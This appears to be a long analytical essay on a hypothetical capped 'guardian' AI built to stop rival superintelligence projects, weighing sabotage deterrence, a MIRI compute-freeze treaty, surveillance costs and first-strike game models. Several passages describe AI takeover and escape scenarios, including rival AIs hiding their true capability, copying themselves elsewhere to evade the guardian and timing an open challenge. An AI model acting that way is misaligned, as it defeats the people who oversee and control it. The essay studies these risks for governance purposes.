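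This favours a guardian with fixed skill and a lot of hardware, because running more copies of the same searcher counts as more effort. The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, and a guardian that had stopped changing its own software would fit that assumption better than most computer systems do. But the model assumes that enough effort will find every flaw. If two of the ten flaws are too subtle for the guardian to recognise, a rival that finds all ten will always have two to use, however many copies the guardian runs.

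The other model is a ground invasion. The defender spreads its forces evenly along a front because it doesn't know where the attack will come, and the attacker concentrates on a few points. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, the front has ten points, at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each, and attackers need more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. With two units, the defender has 0.2 at each point and loses to an attacker of the same size. With five units, it has 0.5 at each point, so no attacker can break through, however large its army, because that would take more than the one unit that can usefully fight there.

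In this example, improving the attackers' skill lowers the ratio of strength they need to win. If they need only equal strength, the defender must have ten units to hold the line. If they need only half the defenders' strength, they can get through even when the defender has filled every point, so extra resources can no longer make up for the defender's inferior skill.

For a guardian, the points on the front are all the places and methods a rival could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention two relevant episodes from the Second World War. France fortified part of its eastern border, and Germany attacked where the fortifications didn't reach. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used disinformation to force Germany to spread its troops among many plausible landing sites. A rival could similarly set up decoy projects for the guardian to raid.

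The models leave out the advantage of striking first, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat separately. A guardian would depend heavily on striking first, so the models may understate its chances early on. The models also don't cover every weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the conditions for their result may hold for defence against drone swarms but are unlikely to hold for missile defence. A guardian might therefore saturate the world with robots and still be unable to protect a city from a nuclear-armed state.

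### When the project belongs to a state

A guardian can treat a company's secret project as a crime, but if it raids a state's project, that state may see the raid as an invasion. Turchin and colleagues warn that if the first AI were created in the United States and had to prevent another one in China, its action could be an act of war under international law.

A guardian meant to suppress foreign projects as soon as it runs is very provocative, and other countries might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike to prevent its creation. Turchin and colleagues cite the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought that merely building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. They add that just intending to build such an AI may attract the attention of foreign and domestic secret services.

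The cap would probably do little to calm anyone. A foreign government would find it hard to check that the cap was real, and a machine with a worldwide army is dangerous to that government whether or not the machine gets smarter. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that Russia would not take solace in an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Waiting is risky too. If other AIs are already advanced when the guardian moves against them, Turchin and colleagues expect them to resist, which could start a war between AIs in which humanity might perish or be taken hostage. They consider using the first AI to seize world power intrinsically risky and recommend looking for better solutions.

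They discuss bringing most of the world together peacefully and using force only against the remaining "rogue states". They also suggest that a superintelligent AI might avoid a military takeover by being very good at finding agreements that benefit everyone. A guardian only somewhat more intelligent than people might manage some of this. For example, it could offer a state cheap energy or medicine in return for inspections. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world would want a great deal in return.

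The likely harm from a conflict may not fall steadily as the guardian gets stronger. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a big advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they arm heavily and fight large wars. When attack has a big advantage, wars are likely but smaller and quicker. The result applies only loosely here because the model assumes two similar states, but it suggests the worst guardian might be one that can only just overpower a major country.

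### Deterrence through sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. MIRI's essay describes possible responses escalating from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and then broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such threats are believable today. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

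MIRI's essay tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds serious problems. A guardian would change some of the answers.

| Condition | Main difficulty for states | Would a guardian do better? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can reach dangerous AI without crossing the red line | Progress is broad and gradual, so a state can creep forward | Not if it has stopped learning where the line should be |
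| The deterrer can monitor the line | Even developers struggle to predict their models' abilities | Yes, while dangerous projects are large |
| The deterrer can explain the line clearly | The proposal doesn't define it precisely | Probably, since one authority would set it |
| The deterrer is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage tends to delay projects, not end them | Yes, if it can occupy the site |
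| The deterrer is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk escalation | Probably, since its makers could build in the willingness |
| The threatened cost exceeds the possible gain | The prize may be control of the world | Only if it makes failure almost certain |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead leaders to take huge risks | No |

For the guardian, the most important dispute is over how long an attack would delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm famous for damaging Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI's essay. A project whose effective compute was growing 3× a year would need less than six weeks to recover from an attack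 that destroyed 11% of its computing power. Recovering from a 90% loss would take 2.1 years at that rate, but less than seven months at 60× a year. In either case, the trained weights might survive in a backup.

The essay's author also draws on tabletop exercises in which players act out a race between the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotage each other, and both keep progressing, but more slowly. The author had not yet seen a game in which AI development halted, even after unrestricted cyberwarfare or physical strikes, but admits the sample is small.

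MIRI's author expects that if sabotage only delays a project, states will threaten wider punishment instead, which is more likely to escalate. States would also need inspections to know when to attack, but they might have to threaten an attack to get them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. They say that many complaints about MAIM are complaints about racing to superintelligence, which would cause the same tensions without MAIM. They also think sabotage is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because it slows the project, makes the state spend money on protection and shows everyone else what the state intends.

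They are persuasive about ambiguity. But their reply on delay works only because MAIM aims just to hold off destabilising projects "for some years" while states build something more stable. A guardian with a 200-year term can't rely on a method that delays a project by a few months each time. It would have to take the hardware, keep the site and prevent the same people from starting again somewhere else, which looks much more like occupation than sabotage.

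The two plans would also conflict. MAIM depends on every state's AI projects staying visible and vulnerable to the others, while a guardian has to be able to survive attacks. A country that started building a guardian would be making the kind of bid for dominance that rivals are supposed to sabotage under MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that others can consider such a bid an act of war. The builders would need the agreement of the other major powers or a way to finish before anyone noticed.

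MIRI's author recommends drawing the red line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. Acting earlier would also help a guardian. Acting at a thousandth of the resistance threshold instead of a tenth would triple its window, to about 6.3 years against rivals that grow 3× a year and 20 months against those that grow 60×. But nearly all the projects it stopped at that size would be harmless.

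## Does holding rivals back require freezing AI progress everywhere?

The earlier a guardian acts, the more harmless work it stops. At the extreme, this becomes a worldwide capability freeze. The argument that a capped guardian needs one goes like this:

1. The guardian's general capability is fixed.
2. Progress in chips, algorithms and AI tools makes it cheaper to build a rival, whether or not anyone intends that.
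3. Once a rival is cheap enough, somebody will build one that the guardian doesn't find in time.
4. A rival that the guardian can't stop will end its control or cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.
5. So the guardian must either halt the progress that makes rivals cheaper or accept that its protection will end.

The guardian's capability is fixed by definition, though people can object to building such a guardian at all. There is good evidence that rivals get cheaper to build while research continues freely, since by most estimates algorithms alone become at least twice as efficient each year. The claims that somebody will build a rival despite the guardian, and that the result will be disastrous, are guesses about what people want and how well the world can defend itself.

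The choice is less stark than the conclusion suggests, because a partial freeze would also prolong the guardian's lead. If a freeze slowed rivals' growth from 3× a year to 1.5×, a 100-fold lead would last 11 years instead of four, and at 1.1× it would last 48. Goertzel wants his AI nanny to be temporary, so the freeze only has to preserve its lead until it retires. For the lead to last 200 years, though, the freeze would have to stop rivals' growth almost completely.

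### Tegmark's Gatekeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a guardian of this kind in "Gatekeeper", one of twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (summarised in Conn 2017, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*). In this scenario, people build a superintelligent AI whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, and some people have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

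In two of Tegmark's other futures, people prevent superintelligence without a machine in charge. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. In "Reversion", people return to an Amish-style pre-technological society. Oddly, by Conn's wording, the machine that is supposed to interfere as little as possible stops technological progress in general, while the surveillance state holds back only progress toward superintelligence.

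Progress could plausibly stop for two reasons. People might eventually run out of things that minds of roughly human ability can invent, so progress would stop without anyone forbidding it. Or the Gatekeeper might have to forbid more and more, because faster chips, automated laboratories and links between brains and computers could all become routes to superintelligence.

If people run out of inventions, the Gatekeeper can maintain a permanent ban with minimal interference, enforcing one rule and otherwise leaving everyone alone. But if the routes to superintelligence keep multiplying, "as little as necessary" has no upper limit, because the interference needed grows as superintelligence gets easier to build. While a project needs a giant data centre, the Gatekeeper might close a few buildings a year. Once a project needs only a home computer, the Gatekeeper would have to watch every home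 computer.

A capped guardian would have to interfere more than a Gatekeeper to enforce the same ban, because it can't safely wait as long before acting. A superintelligence far ahead of everyone could wait until a project was nearly finished and then stop it with a small, well-chosen action.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the MIRI research paper behind the summary discussed earlier, raises a similar open question about how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable. It suggests that if an American national project succeeded, people could leave this question to future superintelligent systems. The makers of a capped guardian couldn't do that, because they would be building it to keep such systems from existing.

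### A freeze written as a treaty

The most detailed design for a freeze is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025. States led by the United States and China would enforce it, not a guardian AI. But a guardian would need similar rules, and the draft gives specific numbers for them.

| Training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| New model, under 10^22 calculations | No approval needed |
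| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| New model, over 10^24 | Banned, apart from exemptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, over 10^23 | Banned |

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. The upper limit is a third of the computing power DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. New training would therefore have to stay well below the frontier. People could keep using the older models, many of which have public weights that nobody can withdraw. The limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to these models.

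Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to do 10^22 calculations, so a run at the upper compute limit would take them about two years.

The draft leaves a good deal of AI unrestricted. It encourages work on drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications, as long as the work doesn't advance general capabilities. A technical body could also exempt things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the limits.

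Limits on training and chips alone would not be enough. If algorithms keep improving 3× a year, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. To keep up, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers if those became dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to try.

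Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A steady decline in that requirement would give the authorities time to see that the agreement was failing, but a jump might not. An approach other than today's deep learning might need so little computing power that its success would end the agreement.

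The draft therefore restricts research into:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI
- training methods that work outside monitored facilities or get around the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs

The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Chip design is on the list partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions can have negligible effects outside AI. That seems optimistic for chip manufacturing, because many of the advances that improve AI chips also make phones and laptops faster.

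They don't expect the first set of limits to stay right. The technical body would test models trained between the lower and upper limits to see how capable a model a given amount of computing power can now produce. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A capped guardian could run the same tests and lower the compute limits and cluster size. Redrawing the boundaries of restricted research would be harder for it, because that takes the kind of up-to-date knowledge the 1946 board wanted its inspectors to have.

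The freeze also has to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips. A member that wanted to leave would first have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb a project, but they could not permanently occupy the territory.

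Even so, MIRI expects the freeze to end. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting them might take decades. MIRI admits that the agreement might fail sooner, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

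The plan is also easier to carry out before AI systems can do much AI research. If running an existing model could speed up the search for better algorithms, inspectors would have to check what people were using models for, as well as what they were training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up that search substantially. That judgement looks dated, because a year later Cunningham and colleagues reported rapid growth in AI-written research code.

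### Letting the tools improve

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes stopping much less. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. He would close the "gates" to AGI and anything beyond it. Systems that lack at least one of the three properties, which he calls Tool AI, could keep improving, and he expects them to transform medicine, science and education.

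Under his plan, governments would track the computing power used for AI and set hard caps on how much anyone could use to train or run a system. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm. The most dangerous systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone built them.

Aguirre is in effect claiming that only AI progress in a certain direction makes rivals cheaper to build. Bostrom defends a broader version of this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. His example is research on using lasers to enrich uranium. Success would make nuclear power slightly cheaper and bombs easier to build in secret, so he thinks the world is better off without the research.

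AI research is harder to sort in this way. A model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins probably does little for somebody building a rival, but a tool that writes and debugs software helps a great deal, and Aguirre himself says AI is contributing more and more to its own improvement. Autonomy may also be the easiest of his three properties to add, since somebody can take a general and very capable tool that asks a person for approval at every step and remove the need for approval.

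The caps on running AI systems would help here, because automated research takes a lot of computing power. But none of the four measures bans research on algorithms, so somebody would have to keep lowering the caps. A guardian that couldn't judge when to lower them would need very strict caps from the start, which would also limit the tools.

Aguirre is probably right that development of narrow tools for medicine and science could continue. General-purpose research assistants, coding tools and more efficient chips are much harder to exempt from a freeze. A capped guardian would not have to freeze all AI progress, but it would have to freeze more than the final step to superintelligence.

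### Defending against attacks instead of banning projects

Another approach lets people build powerful technology but tries to stop them from doing harm with it. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an "active shield". Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe it as a network of defensive systems that would detect an attack and respond. They think defending against a nanotechnology attack is much more achievable than preventing anyone from launching one. People who rely on such a shield don't accept that disaster must follow if the guardian can't stop a rival.

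Their best evidence comes from computer security. If a mathematical proof shows that a program can't be broken in a certain way, no attacker can break it that way, however intelligent. They point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of security and survived a simulated attack that they say no other software has withstood. If enough of the world's computers ran on software like this, the defence would not weaken as attackers became more intelligent, which would suit a capped guardian very well.

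Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes the chip does what its designers specified, and that a manufacturer could have built in a hidden trapdoor. Securing chips against this would reduce performance at least tenfold, and security that reduces it by even 3% already struggles to find users. People can also write bad programs for a secure system. In 2016 hackers took about $60 million in digital currency from the DAO, an automated fund on the Ethereum network, by exploiting a flaw in the fund's software, even though the network itself worked as designed.

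No formal proof protects a human body from an engineered disease. MIRI argues that such weapons are easier to make than to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that attackers could have a temporary advantage even where defence eventually wins, for example if AI systems learned to attack power grids before anyone had secured them. Peterson and colleagues say that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. An active shield might give AI researchers more freedom, but somebody would have to watch every small biology laboratory.

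Installing the shield would also be dangerous. Countries could design it together in advance, because engineers could simulate advanced nanotechnology before they could build it, and then switch the shield on at the same time. But the first country able to build it might decide to attack instead, and others might strike first because they feared this. Peterson and colleagues call this a Hobbesian trap and see no simple answer. A guardian's builders would face much the same problem.

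### Many watchers instead of one

Peterson and colleagues also object to having a single guardian. They argue that if people know enough to make one dominant AI serve human interests, they should use that knowledge to prevent any AI from dominating. Different groups would run many AIs for different purposes, and each would help keep the others in check. These AIs could improve along with the threats, so this arrangement would not require freezing AI progress.

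They take the United States Constitution as their model, because it sets interests against one another and aims to avoid tyranny rather than to produce the best possible government. They say civilisation has already survived many superintelligences, counting states and large companies as such because they can do far more than any individual. This is weak evidence, because states and companies are made up of people and, as Peterson and colleagues acknowledge, some of the work these organisations do can go no faster than a human can think.

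They also agree with Bostrom that AI is more likely to take off suddenly than gradually. A sudden takeoff is the worst case for checks and balances because the first AI might be too far ahead for the others to restrain. They propose spreading the breakthrough widely from the start, but this requires the leading developer to give up its lead, and MIRI warns that releasing highly capable models openly would make misuse much more likely.

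The designers of a capped guardian would lose the main benefit of the cap if they relied on the network, because every defender in it would be an AI that keeps changing, and its goals might change too. The network could tolerate a few failures, but AIs trained by similar methods on similar data might all fail in the same way.

Many watchers could still make a freeze less dangerous to live under. Peterson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitoring:

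- surveillance from the top down, which they think tends to lead to abuse
- surveillance in both directions, so that citizens can also watch the authorities, at the cost of everyone's privacy
- automatic monitoring by a decentralised network that reveals nothing to humans until somebody trips a wire that everyone agreed on beforehand

ThinThread, a programme William Binney started at the US National Security Agency, was an early attempt at the automatic kind. It encrypted data about individuals, which officials could read only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later used a similar system without those protections.

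A tripwire for dangerous AI would become outdated, just as a compute limit does. Someone would have to update it, and whoever could would hold much of the power that the design was meant to keep anyone from having.

### Giving people less reason to build a rival

If everyone gained enough from the existing order, fewer people might want to build a rival AI. Peterson and colleagues favour Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which every living person would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. They expect human skills to lose most of their economic value after AGI, so people without capital would have nothing to trade. Most of each share would stay in trust and reach its owner gradually.

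An unconditional gift gives nobody a reason to obey the guardian, since a person who secretly builds an AI still keeps their share. The draft treaty creates a more direct incentive by allowing only members to run large clusters of AI chips, and only under supervision. A guardian could similarly offer medicine or computing power to countries that accepted inspections.

Incentives probably work best while only states and large companies can build a rival AI. Bostrom thinks changing the preferences of a few powerful states could help a lot when only they can cause a catastrophe. Changing preferences would help much less if almost anyone could cause one. In that case, he estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

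The effect is small because no one knows how many such people it would take. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering three powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people is a shift of only 0.3 powers of ten (log10 2 ≈ 0.3), so the reduction is 0.3/3, or 10%. If the scale covers six powers of ten, the reduction is 5%.

Bostrom is writing about people who want to cause destruction, while most builders of a rival AI would want money, status or security. A guardian could offer them some of these. But if one successful rival is enough to defeat the guardian, it has to satisfy nearly everyone, and somebody who wants to rule the world won't be satisfied with a share of space.

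### What a freeze would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They think the danger of extinction outweighs these drawbacks, but whether it does depends on how long the freeze lasts.

The longer a freeze lasts, the more it must reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI progress lost to a freeze would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. A ten-year freeze would lead to 60 million additional deaths. In a world of eight billion people, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than that. A 200-year freeze would lead to 1.2 billion additional deaths and would have to reduce the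 chance by more than 15 points. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. By this rough calculation, eliminating a 10% risk would justify up to about 133 years of delay.

The calculation leaves out everyone born later. Extinction would prevent their lives, which strengthens the case for a freeze, but a permanent freeze would deny them whatever advances it stopped. Bostrom thinks that ending technological progress altogether would be so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". Tegmark's Gatekeeper might therefore cause this catastrophe while preventing extinction.

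Surveillance is another drawback. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed to watch a population. Governments can feed the results into predictive policing and act against opponents before they have done anything. Democracies also buy and use these tools. A guardian would be especially prone to this abuse, because its job is to find people who might build a dangerous AI and stop them beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that better surveillance could also expose bioterrorists or a group plotting to seize power. However, it would offer little protection if the plotters controlled it.

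A freeze could also make whoever enforces it very hard to remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways a world government could form. One country or coalition could become much stronger than everyone else combined, or the major powers could agree to create one. Such a government could last an extremely long time because it would have no competing states and would have AI to help preserve its constitution.

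Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument supports a treaty between rival powers well, but it supports a guardian less well, because the guardian's makers might be an equally small group. MIRI itself thinks a halt is more likely to lead to lasting authoritarian rule if it comes after one party has won a decisive advantage.

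### Why Bostrom would accept some of these costs

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that wanted to keep this secret would have to close physics departments without saying why, and the excluded physicists would try to guess the reason. A ban on AI research has a similar weakness, because people could learn from a list of forbidden methods which ones are worth trying.

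Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which is over 8,000 people today.

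He considers four ways to make such a world safe:

- restricting technological development
- changing what people want
- extremely effective policing that prevents attacks
- effective global governance

He finds only limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives. A general ability to survive black balls would require much stronger policing and governance. Some inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already in place before anyone made the discovery.

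A guardian could supply both the policing and the governance, so Bostrom's argument is among the best cases anyone has made for one. But it supports surveillance much more than a freeze. Bostrom calls a general halt to research a non-starter and favours only limited restrictions on especially dangerous work. He also treats the hypothesis as an open question and says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger policing and governance, though he calls them serious and already well known. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance to deal with extreme scenarios.

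Bostrom wants a world that can cope with any invention, including those nobody has thought of yet. Even if he is right, a capped guardian wouldn't fully provide that. It could cope only with inventions it was able to understand, unless it stopped people from inventing anything new.

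## What happens once others catch up?

A capped guardian that can't freeze its rivals' progress will lose its lead, but nothing in particular has to happen when a rival catches up. The guardian's job has several parts, and it will probably start failing at them at different times.

The guardian is likely to fail first at recognizing rival projects. It keeps stopping those that resemble the ones it knows, but lets through a project that uses methods it doesn't understand. Nobody notices, because the guardian has no record of what it missed. Next, it becomes too slow to respond. It still finds some projects, but by the time its robots arrive, the rival's AI has copied itself elsewhere. When people hear about a few of these escapes, the guardian's threats lose credibility and more people start projects. Finally, one rival becomes strong enough to stop hiding.

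The table gives a timeline for a guardian that starts with a 100-fold lead. The levels at which each part fails are guesses, chosen only to show how the timing works.

| What happens | Rival's effective compute (guardian = 100) | Years if rivals grow 3× a year | Years at 60× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel projects go unrecognised | 10 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| The response becomes too slow | 30 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
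| Threats lose credibility | 60 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| A rival can act openly | 300 | 5.2 | 1.4 |

At the slower rate in this example, the rival passes parity with the guardian after 4.2 years. By then, the guardian has lost most of its control but could still win an open fight.

None of these failures depends on general capability alone. Whether the guardian recognizes a rival project depends on how familiar the rival's methods are, and whether it can respond in time depends on how quickly it can reach the site. Its credibility depends on what people believe. Each could therefore fail before or after rivals reach parity, and the order can change. For example, a state with nuclear weapons could act openly from the start.

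### Why control may end suddenly

The guardian's threats can stop working after only a small loss of strength. Suppose a group would gain 20 times as much from a successful project as it would lose if the guardian caught it. On average, the project is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If the guardian takes 11 months on average to find a project, a three-year project has a 3.8% chance of finishing undetected, so the group doesn't start. If the guardian takes 12 months, the chance rises to 5.0% and the group goes ahead. Other groups with similar prospects would change their minds at about the same time.

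A rival that hides its progress could make the end look even more sudden, because the guardian can measure its lead only against the progress it sees. Take a rival whose effective compute triples every year. If it appears to have a tenth of the guardian's effective compute but really has half, it will catch up in under eight months instead of just over two years. The rival can also choose when to reveal itself, and it has little reason to do so before it can win. The public might then see no sign of the guardian's decline until the stage described in the last line of the table.

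The decline could also be short. If recursive self-improvement raised a rival's growth from 3× to 60× a year just as the first failure occurred, the last failure would come ten months later instead of 3.1 years.

### One strong rival or many weak ones

One state with a 40% chance of defeating the guardian is about as dangerous as 50 independent groups with a 1% chance each, since 1 − 0.99^50 is also about 40%. But the guardian would have to deal with the two threats differently.

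A rival state has large sites and a government that can sign an agreement, but it may also be able to fight back. If the rivals are 50 separate groups, each is easy to stop, and the guardian could search for them all at once by running more copies of itself. However, no group can make promises for the other 49, so a bargain with one achieves very little.

Weak rivals can also all become stronger at once. If somebody publishes a better algorithm that raises each group's chance from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 40% to 78%. A state that had already discovered the algorithm would gain nothing from its publication.

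What follows the guardian probably also depends on how many rivals catch up. A single strong rival might become the next singleton. If many catch up together, the world again faces the problem that led people to build the guardian, except that everyone now has better AI.

### Would the first to attack win?

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, assumes that developers learn to make AGI that reliably follows its owners' orders. The first owners could then attempt a "pivotal act", a drastic step that prevents anyone else from building AGI. If AI improves fairly slowly, Herd expects them to need conventional methods, such as hacking rival projects and then monitoring everyone. These methods could fail or escalate to nuclear war, so the owners might not dare to use them.

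AGI would then spread. Before long, any owner could order an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, improve itself and attack when ready. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. The players here get only one round, and their number keeps growing. He thinks the first owner to attack would probably win, and that this owner would tend to be the worst of them, because decent people hesitate to order mass destruction.

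One commenter saw a contradiction. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because winning includes stopping others from building new AIs. But if a pivotal act is too hard, the winner of the first attack can't stop newer AIs from displacing it. Herd replied that an act can be feasible but still difficult and bloody, so people might put it off until somebody worse did it. The commenter's second case fairly describes a capped guardian, which might win at first and then be unable to hold its position.

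Another commenter argued that the defenders would also have AGI, and far more resources than a renegade, so rapid growth would help both sides. Herd replied that a ruthless owner would start growing at full speed while everyone else was still reluctant to turn the moon into a weapons factory. He also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, since releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it, though he called the overall balance between attack and defence unknown.

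A third objection was that early AGI might be hard to hide. It might improve itself only by helping with research and training runs, which would take a large cluster of commercial chips or extremely precise manufacturing. Herd accepted that this would delay his scenario until robots had roughly human abilities, which he expected within ten years. This objection is probably the most useful one for a guardian, because the danger would then depend on equipment that inspectors can look for. It stops being useful once algorithms improve enough for a small, hidden cluster to do the work.

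Somebody also pointed out that with more players, the natural coalition against any aggressor is larger. Herd granted that nuclear deterrence might get stronger with more nuclear powers. He doubted that this would carry over to AGI, because an owner whose AGI could produce everything it needed would not depend on allies and might expect to survive a war.

Herd's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. In that game, attacking is the better choice whatever the other player does. If both sides would rather share a peaceful world than win a war, each has a reason to attack only because it fears the other. Suppose peace is worth 10 to a player, attacking a peaceful opponent 8, a war that both start 3, and suffering a surprise attack 0. Attacking is then the better choice only if the player thinks the other side is more than 40% likely to attack. If AI made peace worth 20,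 that threshold would rise to 80%. Herd agreed with a commenter that plans to share the gains from AI would reduce the urge to strike first, though mainly among a few owners. He expected such plans to work less well once teenagers and malcontents had AGI.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligent AIs under different governments, but not indefinitely. He hoped that the first people with AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. That AGI would act as a guardian, but it would keep improving, and its role was meant to be temporary.

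### Strike, hide or bargain

In Herd's world all the players are improving. When one of them is a capped guardian, waiting helps only its rivals.

In a simple model, control of the future is worth 100 to each side, and each side loses 20 if they go to war. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effective compute. The rival's effective compute starts at a tenth of the guardian's and triples every year.

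| Year | Guardian's lead | Guardian's chance of winning a war | Value to the guardian of striking then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 91% | 71 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 77% | 57 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 53% | 33 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 27% | 7 |

If war is coming anyway, the guardian should start it immediately, while the rival should delay it as long as possible, because a war is worth −11 to the rival in year 0 and 53 in year 3. The rival therefore gains by looking weak or going unnoticed.

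Both sides could do better with a deal than with a war. In year 0 they might agree that the guardian stays in charge and the rival gets benefits worth 15, perhaps cheap energy and a say in how the guardian behaves. The guardian would keep 85 instead of 71, and the rival would gain 15 instead of losing 11. But the rival could accept, keep growing in secret and demand far more in year 3. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The guardian therefore has to verify the rival's current strength and confirm that it has stopped growing.

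Verification is risky for both the guardian and its rivals. A rival that proves its strength shows the guardian where to strike. The rival also learns which defences to build when the guardian proves it can still strike. A guardian that has stopped improving may also fail to understand what it is inspecting. Inspections would be easiest to arrange and interpret early, but a guardian that still has a tenfold lead may have little reason to bargain.

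The guardian's goals might also prevent it from attacking a rival before the rival catches up. Goertzel's design, for example, includes an inhibition against unpopular actions, which could rule out a surprise attack on a country that had not yet harmed anyone. A rival that knew this would have less reason to fear an attack while it waited.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a lead of this kind, in nuclear weapons, and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union. Its monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first atomic bomb test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

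American intelligence expected the US monopoly on the atomic bomb to last longer than it did. In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one 13 months later, in August 1949. The CIA gave the same dates again on 20 September, three weeks after the test. Spies had helped the Soviet project a great deal, and its first bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium design.

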